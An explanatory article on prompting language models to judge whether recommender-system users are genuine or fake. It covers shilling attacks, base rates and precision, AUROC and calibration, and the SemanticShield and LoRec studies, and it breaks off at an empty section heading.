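# Asking a general-purpose language model whether a user's behaviour is genuine: prompts, confidence scores and cut-offs

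## What the auditor is asked, and how its verdicts are scored

Online shops, film sites and social networks act on records of what their users do, for example by recommending films based on past ratings. Some of these records come from fake accounts created to move a ranking. Platforms have long used statistical detectors to find such accounts. A newer method is to give a user's record to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions, and instruct it to judge whether the record looks genuine. A model in this role is called an auditor, and the list of items or actions that the platform holds for one user is that user's interaction history. The auditor usually returns a number, which the platform turns into a decision.

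### One user with eight ratings

An invented user of a film site has rated eight films on a scale of one to five stars. Seven are famous: *Toy Story* (4), *Alien* (4), *Titanic* (3), *Fargo* (4), *Casablanca* (4), *Jurassic Park* (4) and *The Godfather* (5). The eighth is *Harbour of Glass*, a made-up drama that only a dozen people on the site have rated, and this user gave it five stars. The user may simply like an obscure film, but the record also fits a shilling attack, in which somebody adds fake user profiles to a recommender system to promote or demote chosen items.

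Producers may profit by feeding a recommender false information so that it favours their products over a competitor's, as Lam and Riedl pointed out in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. Amazon, Sony and eBay have all reported such attacks, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025). Push attacks promote an item and nuke attacks demote one, as the survey *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) explains. A typical fake profile combines an extreme rating for the target with "filler" ratings of other items. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) simulated nuke attacks on real film ratings, in which every fake profile gave one star to a well-loved film. One version gave the filler films their most common rating, so that the profile looked ordinary apart from the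 target; a cruder version gave them all the top rating. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), also covers attacks with no particular target, often by a rival platform, that aim to spoil everyone's recommendations. It describes a shift from fixed recipes, which defenders learn to recognise, to attacks that a program optimises against the recommender.

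Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, write the optimised kind as two nested problems. With $R$ for the genuine interactions and $R_M$ for the fake ones, the attacker looks for

$$R_M=\arg\max_{R_M}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(R\cup R_M,\ \theta^*),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big(f_\theta(R\cup R_M)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the recommender, and $\theta^*$ denotes its parameters after training on the mixed data. The attacker therefore chooses fake ratings for their effect on the recommender after it trains on them. A fake profile can have the intended effect without looking strange to a reader.

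An auditor handles the eight ratings in four steps.

1. A program writes the history as text, one line per film, such as "Fargo (1996), crime: 4 stars". This step fixes what the model has to go on. If the program leaves out the dates, the model cannot pick up eight ratings within one minute. And because the text covers a single user, it gives no hint of it if nine of the film's other raters also praised *Harbour of Glass* the same night.
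2. The program puts the text into a prompt. The prompt typically assigns a role, describes how genuine users of the site behave, sets a scale and an answer format, and ends with the eight lines. The template in *SemanticShield* follows this plan and requests a score from 1 to 5.
3. The program reads a score from the answer. Suppose the model writes two sentences of reasoning and then "probability genuine: 0.35"; the program looks for the number in the agreed place. A platform with access to token probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, can use the probability of the word "genuine" instead.
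4. The program applies a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, a score of 0.35 marks the user as fake. At 0.3 the same user passes, and choosing between those values is a problem of its own.

The procedure is zero-shot, meaning that the model is given instructions but no training on the task and no labelled examples in the prompt. It is still zero-shot if the prompt describes normal behaviour. But a platform that tunes its cut-off on accounts it has already investigated is using labels, even if the model never receives them.

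The main reason to want such a method is that it doesn't need labelled accounts for training. These are hard to get because attackers hide what they are doing, so someone has to investigate each account before labelling it. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, recommend zero-shot classification where annotation is expensive or the set of labels changes often. They worked with topics, customer requests, sentiment and fact-checking, so their argument applies only partly to fake users. An auditor's two labels stay the same, but the attacks behind "fake" change. A platform can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, whereas a trained detector needs examples of the new attack. The model can also give its reasons in plain language, which a human reviewer can check against the record. However, it may be less accurate than a trained detector. Cook and Song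 cite evidence that smaller models trained for a specific classification task often beat larger zero-shot ones.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Once the cut-off is set, every user falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented, but they keep the ratio used by Li and colleagues, who added one fake user for every hundred genuine ones in their experiments.

| | Fake users | Genuine users | All |
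|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fake | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Passed as genuine | 10 | 9,800 | 9,810 |
| All | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of fake users whom the auditor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine users whom it flags, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged users who are fake, here 90 of 290, or 31%. So more than two thirds of the users the platform is about to ban are genuine, even though the detection rate is high and the false alarm rate is low.

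The cause is the base rate, the share of fake users among all users judged, which is about 1% here. Writing $b$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bD}{bD+(1-b)F}.$$

With the same auditor and equal numbers of fake and genuine users, precision would be 98%. Testing on a balanced set can therefore make an auditor look far safer than it would be on a live platform. Accuracy can hide a failure to catch fake users, because a program that never flags anyone still classifies 99% of the users in the table correctly.

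### "Is this user genuine?" and "How sure are you?"

A prompt can request either of two easily confused numbers. "How likely is this user to be genuine?" calls for a genuineness score, where 0 means certainly fake and 1 certainly genuine. "Is this user genuine or fake, and how sure are you of your verdict?" calls for a verdict and a confidence in it, so a firm verdict of "fake" comes with a *high* number. If the model writes "fake, 0.9" and the program stores 0.9 as a genuineness score, it records a strongly suspected account as very likely genuine. Some papers, including *SemanticShield*, call a genuineness score a "confidence score".

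Psychologists draw the same distinction in experiments on people. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate "type 1" performance, which is how well people tell two states of the world apart, from "type 2" performance, which is how well their confidence tells their correct answers from their mistakes. They also describe a rating scale that, like a genuineness score, runs from "sure A" to "sure B", with the doubtful answers in the middle.

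If the genuineness score $g$ and the confidence in the verdict are consistent and the cut-off is 0.5, one can be converted into the other. A score of at least 0.5 gives the verdict "genuine" with confidence $g$, and a lower score gives "fake" with confidence $1-g$. An example with ten invented users shows how this affects the evaluation.

| User | Truth | Genuineness score | Verdict at 0.5 | Confidence | Correct? |
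|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genuine | 0.9 | genuine | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | genuine | 0.9 | genuine | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | genuine | 0.9 | genuine | 0.9 | yes |
| 4 | genuine | 0.7 | genuine | 0.7 | yes |
| 5 | genuine | 0.7 | genuine | 0.7 | yes |
| 6 | genuine | 0.3 | fake | 0.7 | no |
| 7 | fake | 0.9 | genuine | 0.9 | no |
| 8 | fake | 0.3 | fake | 0.7 | yes |
| 9 | fake | 0.3 | fake | 0.7 | yes |
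| 10 | fake | 0.1 | fake | 0.9 | yes |

Discrimination is how well a score ranks one class above the other. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one case is drawn at random from each class, the case from the class that should score higher does. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

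AUROC depends on which two classes are compared. For the genuineness score, the classes are genuine users and fake users. The table gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one genuine and one fake user. The genuine user has the higher score in 16 pairs and ties in 5, so with ties counted as half, AUROC is 18.5/24, or 0.77. For confidence, the classes are correct and incorrect verdicts, following the definition in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). These give 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in 4 pairs and ties in 8, so AUROC is exactly 0.5.

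The same ten answers thus separate fake users from genuine ones fairly well, but their confidence scores don't help the platform find the wrong verdicts. A human reviewer would find one error among the five verdicts with confidence 0.7 and one among the five with confidence 0.9. Research on language models' confidence mostly reports AUROC for separating correct answers from incorrect ones, while a platform looking for fakes needs the AUROC for separating fake users from genuine ones. An AUROC of 0.77 on the first task is not comparable with 0.77 on the second.

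Real models can also classify well while giving confidence scores that don't flag their mistakes. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models could tell words they had generated from words a user had supplied. In the shorter sessions, Llama 3.3 70B's sensitivity index, on which zero means no discrimination, rose from 2.01 to 2.28 when the model received feedback after each answer. But with feedback, the AUROC for separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones by confidence was 0.34, which is worse than chance, so its mistakes tended to carry higher confidence. The task is very different from fraud detection, but the result shows that we can't assume a model that classifies well will be less confident when it is wrong.

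### Good ranking and honest numbers

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the scores are calibrated, nine in ten users with a score of 0.9 are genuine.

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting $N$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and comparing confidence with accuracy in each. For a genuineness score, the comparison is between the average score in a bin and the share of users there who are genuine, which is how *TCE* (2023) sets out ECE for the probability of a single class:

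$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share genuine}_m-\text{average score}_m\,\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of users in bin $m$. With ten bins, each score in the table has a bin to itself. Of the four users at 0.9, three are genuine, a gap of 0.15. Both users at 0.7 are genuine, a gap of 0.30. One of three at 0.3 is genuine (a gap of 0.03), and the single user at 0.1 is fake (0.10). Weighted by the number of users, the gaps come to 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.01, so ECE is 0.14.

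ECE also changes with the question. For the confidence column, it measures the gap between confidence and the share of correct verdicts. That share is 0.8 at both confidence levels and differs from each level by 0.1, so ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each score $g_i$ and the truth $y_i$, with $y_i=1$ for a genuine user and 0 for a fake one:

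$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. User 1 contributes $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$, and user 7, the fake with a score of 0.9, contributes 0.81, almost half the total of 1.70. Dividing that total by ten gives 0.17. The confidence column also gives 0.17, because replacing $g$ with $1-g$ and "genuine" with "fake" leaves every squared distance unchanged.

Two other sets of scores for the same ten users show that a set can rank users well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. In the compressed set, all six genuine users get 0.95 and all four fakes get 0.85. In the constant set, every user gets 0.6, the share of users who are genuine.

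| | Scores in the table above | Compressed scores | Constant scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, genuine against fake | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The compressed scores rank users perfectly, and a cut-off of 0.9 would catch every fake without a false alarm. But they are very poor as probabilities. The users given an 85% chance of being genuine are all fake, and a cut-off of 0.5 would catch none of them. The constant scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding fakes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a classifier labels ten animal pictures, seven of them cats, and always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. Pavlovic also warns that ECE depends on the bins. With five bins instead of ten, the compressed scores of 0.85 and 0.95 share a bin, their errors partly cancel,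 and ECE falls from 0.37 to 0.31.

The constant scores get a better Brier score than the compressed scores, even though the compressed scores rank users perfectly. In the decomposition that Fleming and Lau describe, the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration penalty, minus "resolution", the degree to which different scores go with different frequencies. The variance is 0.24 for all three sets. The compressed scores have the maximum resolution, 0.24, but a calibration penalty of 0.29, so their Brier score is 0.29. The constant scores have zero resolution and no penalty, so theirs is 0.24. On a platform where 1% of users are fake, the variance is only about 0.01, so a program that assigns everybody a score of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.01 and an ECE of zero. Neither figure means much there without a measure of ranking.

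Experiments on language models have run into the same problem. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence: the model's written statement, agreement between its repeated answers, and its internal state. Their ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but agreement between answers had more than twice the resolution of the written statement. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence. ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model only shifted its stated confidence among a few values it used often.

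Whether calibration or ranking matters more is debatable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration more useful in deployment, since people and programs act on the number itself. That seems right for a platform that reads 0.9 as "nine in ten" or weighs the score against the harm of a wrongful ban. For an auditor that only has to sort users by a cut-off, ranking looks more important, because calibration is easier to fix afterwards. One method that Guo and colleagues review replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed there. It would turn the compressed 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0, but leave the constant 0.6 unchanged. This method needs a separate set of users whose status the platform already knows, and a shortage of such users was the main reason for using a zero-shot auditor.

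## SemanticShield: a 1-to-5 score for recommender users

A platform with no accounts of known status can still choose a cut-off in advance and hope that the model's scores suit it. Li and colleagues did this in a September 2025 experiment. They instructed Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024, to score recommender users from 1 to 5, and they treated every score below 3 as "fake". The model had no training on the task. They also trained a much smaller model to do the same job, and strictly speaking the name SemanticShield refers only to that smaller model.

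Older detectors work from the pattern of who interacted with what. They can find that two users have forty films in common, but they have no information about the films. Li and colleagues also wanted to use titles and descriptions, because a history that looks normal as a set of item numbers may make little sense as one person's taste. Two statistical filters in their system pick out suspects, and the language model audits only those.

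### Two filters choose the suspects

The similarity filter starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing data, reduces each user's row to a short list of numbers, $z_u$, that keeps the main differences between users. The filter then computes the similarity $s$ of every pair of users:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{z_u\cdot z_v}{\lVert z_u\rVert\,\lVert z_v\rVert},\qquad S_{\text{PCA}}=\{\,u : s(u,v)>\delta\ \text{for some other user } v\,\}.$$

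The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A user becomes a suspect if even one other user is more similar than the threshold $\delta$. This rule is meant to catch fake profiles, because a program producing dozens of them from one recipe will often produce near-copies. However, two genuine fans of the same film series can match too. Such matches become more likely as a platform grows, because there are more users whom each user might resemble.

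The unpopular-item filter looks for users who spend much of their activity on obscure items. Writing $I(u)$ for the items that user $u$ has interacted with, and $I_{\text{unpop}}$ for the items with the fewest users, it selects

$$S_{\text{UNPOP}}=\left\{\,u : \frac{|I(u)\cap I_{\text{unpop}}|}{|I(u)|}\ \ge\ \tau\,\right\}.$$

For the invented user with seven famous films and *Harbour of Glass*, the ratio is 1/8, or 0.125, if only *Harbour of Glass* counts as unpopular. A threshold $\tau$ of 0.1 would make this user a suspect, while a threshold of 0.2 would not.

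The suspects are all the users whom at least one filter selects, $S=S_{\text{PCA}}\cup S_{\text{UNPOP}}$. Everybody else passes as genuine without the language model seeing their histories, so a fake user who resembles nobody and keeps to popular items would go undetected. Li and colleagues varied $\delta$ and $\tau$ on film data and found that the filters' performance stayed stable over a wide range. This stability is useful because a platform without labelled accounts has no good way to tune the two thresholds. They also report that the filters caught nearly all the fakes along with a small fraction of the genuine users.

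### The parts of the prompt

The prompt starts with text that is the same for every user of a given site, then lists the suspect's items. The text opens by assigning the model a role: "You are a behavioral auditor within an adversarial recommender system." This implies that attackers exist, which may make the model more likely to judge a user suspicious than a neutral opening would.

The next part of the template is the guidelines, which contain "prior knowledge". Li and colleagues describe this as context about how genuine users behave in the particular recommender system. They have released their code, but the paper prints a placeholder instead of the wording. The wording could matter a lot. For example, someone who buys baby clothes, work boots and a ball gown may be shopping for a family. If the prompt includes that possibility, the model should judge the history differently than if it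 treats each account as reflecting a single person's taste.

The prompt then requires detailed reasoning followed by a judgment. The reasoning comes first because a language model produces text from left to right, so it can base the score on what it has already written. An explanation written after the score could only justify it. The judgment is a whole number from 1 to 5, where 5 means the user is most likely to be genuine. A response template fixes the layout of the answer so that a program can find the score.

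The interaction history follows these instructions. It lists every item with which the user has a recorded interaction, with the item's features in brackets. The template has no place for star ratings or dates, so a film that the user hated looks the same as one that the user loved. The invented user's history would show eight titles but not the five stars for *Harbour of Glass*. The template also has no place for the filters' findings. If the filters flagged a user for having a near-identical double, which is strong evidence of an attack, the model has to judge the list without that evidence.

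The program counts scores of 3, 4 and 5 as genuine and scores of 1 and 2 as fake. A score of 3 is the middle of the scale, so uncertain cases count as genuine. Li and colleagues give no reason for this choice. It seems sensible when nearly all users are genuine, but the filters have already raised the share of fakes among the users the model scores.

### Six attacks on three sites

The experiments used three public datasets. ML-1M contains about a million ratings that 6,040 users gave to some 3,900 films, with each film's title, genre and year. MIND records what 50,000 people read on a news site, with headlines and abstracts. Clothing comes from Amazon reviews and includes descriptions, brands and prices. Li and colleagues kept only the 10,560 most active of its roughly 2.5 million users.

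In the SemanticShield experiments, attackers promoted five randomly chosen items in each dataset, using fake users equal in number to 1% of the genuine ones. Each fake user had as many interactions as the average genuine user. On ML-1M that average is about 166, so the five promoted films could make up at most about 3% of the fake history the auditor judged, and the rest was filler.

Two of the attacks, Random and Bandwagon, follow simple rules. The other four (PoisonRec, PipAttack, GTA and CLeaR) use deep learning to choose the fake interactions. None is designed to produce a history that a language model would classify as genuine, since all six predate the use of such an auditor against them.

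The table gives averages over the six attacks. Each cell shows the detection rate, the false alarm rate and, in brackets, the precision calculated from them, all in percent. Li and colleagues report the two rates but not the precision.

| Detector | ML-1M | MIND | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21.39 / 16.79 (1) | 34.17 / 44.22 (1) | 26.39 / 31.68 (1) |
| CBS | 95.00 / 1.59 (37) | 86.39 / 1.67 (34) | 76.94 / 1.77 (30) |
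| GAGE | 40.28 / 24.87 (2) | 83.33 / 5.25 (14) | 88.89 / 6.46 (12) |
| DGA-MFCA | 58.89 / 10.06 (6) | 81.39 / 17.09 (5) | 65.00 / 7.65 (8) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 92.70 / 0.72 (56) | 86.08 / 0.97 (47) | 91.60 / 2.29 (29) |
| SemanticShield, trained | 100.00 / 0.07 (93) | 99.44 / 0.24 (81) | 99.72 / 0.51 (66) |

Three of the four older detectors did badly. PCA-VarSelect uses PCA to look for unusual users, GAGE clusters users in a graph, and DGA-MFCA looks for groups that act together. Their results varied widely around their averages. DGA-MFCA caught every fake user in the PoisonRec attack on ML-1M and none in the PoisonRec attack on Clothing. This may be because a method that looks for groups tends to find or miss a whole group. The language model judges one user at a time, and its lowest detection rate was 69%, against PipAttack on MIND.

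CBS, a 2015 method that spreads suspicion from user to user through the items they share, was a much stronger rival. On ML-1M and MIND, it had a slightly higher detection rate than the untrained auditor but raised more false alarms. On Clothing, the auditor caught far more fakes but raised more false alarms than CBS. Neither method beat the other on both measures on any of the three datasets, although Li and colleagues emphasise the auditor's high detection and low false alarms.

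The comparison is also less even than it looks. The published detection rates for the older methods are all multiples of one sixtieth, and the false alarm rates fit about 6,040 genuine users, so each test seems to have included about 60 fakes, whichever dataset was used. On those numbers, CBS flagged between 151 and 156 users in all 18 tests, which suggests that it was set to flag a nearly fixed share of users. Because it flagged about 153 users and only 60 were fake, its precision could not have exceeded about 39%, even if it had caught every fake. Flagging fewer users might have brought its false alarms down to the auditor's level, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how many fakes it would then have missed.

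Sixty fakes is also a small sample, so catching one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by 1.7 percentage points. If an auditor catches 56 of 60, a 95% confidence interval for its underlying detection rate runs from about 84% to 97%. (In six of the Llama auditor's 18 results, the rates fit only a total of 58 or 59 fakes, so one or two seem to be missing from the count.) The averages over six attacks are steadier, but a gap of two or three points between detectors on one dataset is little evidence that one is better.

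The results don't make clear what made a fake history look fake. On ML-1M the Random attack had the auditor's lowest detection rate, 90%, even though random filler should be the least coherent. More text per item did not clearly help. The auditor's false alarm rate was lowest on ML-1M, where it had only a title, genre and year, and highest on Clothing, where it had full descriptions. The model may already have known the films, or genuine clothing purchases may be more mixed because people buy for others, but Li and colleagues did not test either explanation.

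### How many flagged users were genuine

The precision figures come from the formula that combines the base rate with the detection and false alarm rates. With one fake for every hundred genuine users, it simplifies to

$$\text{precision}=\frac{D}{D+100F}.$$

For the untrained auditor, this gives 92.70/(92.70 + 72), or 56%, on ML-1M; 86.08/(86.08 + 97), or 47%, on MIND; and 91.60/(91.60 + 229), or 29%, on Clothing. In an average attack on ML-1M, the auditor would flag about 56 fake users and 43 genuine ones. On Clothing, it would flag about 55 fake users and 138 genuine ones.

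If a platform banned everyone with a score below 3, about 44% of the users it banned on ML-1M would thus be genuine, as would 53% on MIND and 71% on Clothing. Scores of 1 and 2 are supposed to mean that a user is unlikely to be genuine, but on MIND and Clothing most users with those scores were genuine. The percentages also differ between datasets, so a platform could not assume that a low score means the same thing on its site as on another.

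The 1% base rate was chosen for the experiment. If a site had one fake user per thousand genuine ones and the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, precision on ML-1M would fall from 56% to 11%.

### The model's own error rate

A false alarm rate of 0.72% suggests that the language model almost never mistakes a genuine user for a fake. That reading is wrong, because the rate covers all genuine users, including those whom the filters had cleared. The model could not have made a mistake about them. If $q$ is the share of genuine users whom the filters send to the auditor, and $e$ is the share of those whom the auditor wrongly flags, the reported false alarm rate is

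$$F=q\,e.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the filters sent on 5% of the genuine users of ML-1M and all 60 fakes.

| Assumed suspect pool, ML-1M | Fake users | Genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 60 | 6,040 |
| Sent to the auditor (assumed) | 60 | 302 |
| Flagged by the auditor | 56 | 43 |

The auditor would then have wrongly flagged 43 of the 302 genuine users whose histories it read, or 14%, which is about twenty times the reported rate. If it had read the histories of 10% of genuine users, its error rate would have been 7%, and if it had read those of 2%, the rate would have been 36%.

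Li and colleagues also report that the trained model classified more than 95% of the suspects correctly on each dataset, which puts a rough upper limit on this error rate. On Clothing, the trained model's false alarm rate of 0.51% amounts to about 31 people. Those 31 mistakes were less than 5% of the suspects, so there were more than 620 suspects, of whom at most 60 were fake. The untrained auditor wrongly flagged about 138 of the 560 or more genuine suspects, so its false alarm rate among them was below about 25%. The same calculation gives a similar limit for MIND. Both calculations assume that the two models worked behind the same filters with the same thresholds, as the paper describes.

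The filters prevent many false alarms. In the assumed example, the filters alone would have caught all 60 fakes among 362 suspects, a precision of 17%. The auditor raised this to 56% but missed four fakes. Without the filters, an auditor that wrongly flagged 14% of all 6,040 genuine users would have raised roughly 870 false alarms, and its precision would have been about 6%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the genuine users whom the filters select are likely to be the ones who look oddest. The reported rates come from the filters and the model together, so a platform that adopted only the prompt should not expect to match them.

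Most of the misses, however, came from the untrained auditor rather than the filters. On ML-1M, the trained model caught every fake user in all six attacks, so the filters must have passed all of them on. The untrained auditor read their histories and still missed 7% of them. Likewise, on MIND the trained model caught 59 of the 60 PipAttack users, while the untrained auditor caught only 69%.

### Training a small model with four rewards

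SemanticShield itself is a trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters compared with Llama's 70 billion. Li and colleagues kept the prompt's structure but replaced the 1-to-5 score with a choice between two labels, "Real" and "Fake". They reasoned that this would be easier for a small model and would reduce the risk of overfitting.

The training data combined 54 groups of fake users with an equal number of genuine users. The fake groups came from running each of the six attacks three times on each dataset, promoting unpopular items, popular items and a random mixture in turn. The trained version is not zero-shot, because it needs thousands of simulated interactions with known labels, but nobody has to investigate real accounts.

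The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers about the same user, and a program gives each answer a numerical reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The reward for answer $o_i$ is a sum of four parts:

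$$r_i=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{clarity}}+r_{\text{consist}}+r_{\text{task}}.$$

The format reward goes to answers that follow the response template exactly. The clarity reward goes to answers whose reasoning is a list of numbered steps, which a program detects by pattern matching. The consistency part penalises an answer whose reasoning calls the user fake while its label is "Real", or the reverse. None of the three checks whether the reasoning is accurate, so the neat numbering in the trained model's explanations is not evidence that the steps are correct.

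The task reward is $+R_1$ for a correct label, $-R_1$ for calling a genuine user fake, and $-R_2$ for calling a fake user genuine, with $R_2$ larger than $R_1$. The printed formula therefore matches the stated intention of punishing missed fakes more heavily.

This amounts to a cut-off built into the training. Suppose that the model's evidence about a user implies a probability $p$ that the user is fake. The label "Fake" then earns $pR_1-(1-p)R_1$ on average, and the label "Real" earns $(1-p)R_1-pR_2$. "Fake" is the better answer when

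$$p>\frac{2R_1}{3R_1+R_2}.$$

With equal penalties, the dividing line is 0.5. If missing a fake costs twice as much as a false alarm, it falls to 0.4.

However, GRPO may largely cancel this effect. It compares answers about the same user, and in its original form it divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group. For example, if four answers about a fake user differ only in the label and one is wrong, $R_1=1$ and $R_2=2$ give rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −2. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Setting $R_2=1$ gives the same normalised values. So the heavier penalty matters only when the answers also differ in format, clarity or consistency, because it gives the label more weight relative to them. Li and colleagues write that they normalise rewards within each group, and they did not train a version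 with equal penalties for comparison. The heavier penalty may therefore contribute little to the high detection rate.

Training had a large effect. Average detection rose to at least 99.4% on all three datasets, and false alarms fell to about a tenth of the untrained auditor's on ML-1M and about a quarter on the other two. The resulting precision is 93% on ML-1M, 81% on MIND and 66% on Clothing, so about a third of the flagged Clothing users would still be genuine. The result fits the evidence Cook and Song cite that small trained classifiers beat large zero-shot ones. We can't tell from it whether a score or a label is the better output, because the two auditors also differed in size and training.

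The model had trained on all six attacks used in these tests. Li and colleagues therefore added two that it had not seen, GOAT and FedRecAttack. Detection was 100% for both on ML-1M. On MIND it was 100% for GOAT and 98.33% for FedRecAttack, and on Clothing it was 96.67% for GOAT and 98.33% for FedRecAttack. False alarm rates hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model had not just memorised the six attacks. But the genuine users still came from the same three sites, so it is unclear how well the trained model would work on a site with different items and customs.

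Because the model gives only two labels, a platform that finds 66% precision too low can't make it stricter by moving a cut-off, as it could with a score. The platform would have to retrain the model or read the probabilities behind its labels.

### What removing the fakes did for recommendations

Li and colleagues also measured whether auditing restored recommendation quality. One of their measures, HR@50, is how often an item that a user really chose appears among the top 50 recommendations. On ML-1M, it was 34.65% with clean data, 34.34% under attack, 34.40% after auditing with the untrained auditor and 34.50% after auditing with SemanticShield. There was little quality to restore because the attacks had done little damage to recommendations in general.

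On Clothing, NDCG@50, a related measure that gives more credit to items near the top of the list, fell from 1.481 to 1.450 under attack. With the untrained auditor it was 1.438, slightly worse than with no defence. Losing data from genuine users who were wrongly flagged could explain this, though a difference this small could be chance. The attacks aimed to promote five items, but neither measure shows how often those items still reached users.

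### Untested choices, and newer models

The untrained auditor scored users from 1 to 5, but the published results cover only one cut-off, which flags scores of 1 and 2. Flagging only users with a score of 1 would have reduced false alarms or left them unchanged, and flagging scores of 1 to 3 would have caught at least as many fakes. The size of either effect depends on how the scores were spread. If Llama mostly answered 2 or 4, for example, adding the 3s would have changed almost nothing, while flagging only the 1s would have cleared most of the flagged users, including fakes. Li and colleagues do not report the spread or compare other ways to choose the cut-off.

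The SemanticShield paper also reports no AUROC and no calibration measure, such as the share of genuine users at each score. It did not test different prompts, so readers cannot tell how much the role, the prior knowledge or the written reasoning contributed, or whether a 0-to-100 scale would have ranked users better than the 1-to-5 scale.

Much stronger models have appeared since Llama 3, but nobody seems to have published a replication of the 1-to-5 auditor with any of them. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) later included a method called SemanticShield in its comparison, but that method compares numerical summaries of users' reviews with an average for genuine users and does not prompt an auditor.

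The closest test of a newer model is in *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of manipulation, in which sellers alter an item's title or description so that a recommender built on a language model ranks it higher. One baseline, a zero-shot detector based on GPT-5, had to decide from the text alone whether somebody had tampered with it. It caught 32% of the altered texts on Amazon data with a false alarm rate of 2%, and 17% on Yelp data with a false alarm rate that rounds to zero. Adding a few randomly chosen labelled examples to the prompt raised detection to 69% on Amazon and 54% on Yelp, and false alarms to 5% and 2%.

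These numbers are not comparable with Llama's, because a short product title offers much less evidence than a history of 166 films, and some of the alterations were as slight as a swapped synonym. They do show that a capable model can be far too reluctant to call something fake when it has only instructions. The baseline's precision on Amazon was 95%, but Yang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of altered and original texts. With one altered text per hundred originals, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of roughly 14%. Because the detector returned only a yes or no, its low detection rate could mean either that GPT-5 could not tell the texts apart or that it could but used a poor cut-off.

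## LoRec: using the model's internal response instead of a stated score

*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an older defence for recommenders that puts a question about fraud to Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. A small trained network then uses the model's internal response to help estimate how likely the user is to be fake. This avoids the problem of a badly placed verdict because the defence never reads the verdict.

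LoRec is now dated. It uses Llama 2, which is several generations old, and the later recommender defences on Zhang's publication list rely on adversarial training or denoising instead of a language model's knowledge. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still uses LoRec as an example of how language models can help against fake users.

### A question without a written answer

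The LoRec prompt states the setting, such as news recommendation, and lists the user's items with features like title and category. It ends with "Please assess the likelihood of this user being a fraudster." Unlike the SemanticShield prompt, it doesn't give the model a role or a scale for its answer. LoRec uses neither a written score nor token probabilities.

LoRec uses the model's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers, instead of a stated score. A further step shortens this list to a vector $l_u$ for each user $u$. The question presumably matters because it makes those numbers reflect features of the user's history that bear on fraud.

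LoRec protects sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the items so far. Its other source of evidence is the recommender itself. For each item in a user's history, the network receives the recommender's representation of the item and the recommender's prediction at that point. The network condenses these into a summary $r_u$, and its last layers turn the summary into a probability $p_u$ that the user is fake. A high $p_u$ therefore means "fake", the reverse of a genuineness score.

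Training connects the two sources by rewarding similarity between $r_u$ and $l_u$. In the full system, the language model influences how the network summarises a history, but the final probability comes from the summary alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant, LLM4Dec, which depends on the language model's response and gets no feedback from the recommender.

### Training on labels that are partly wrong

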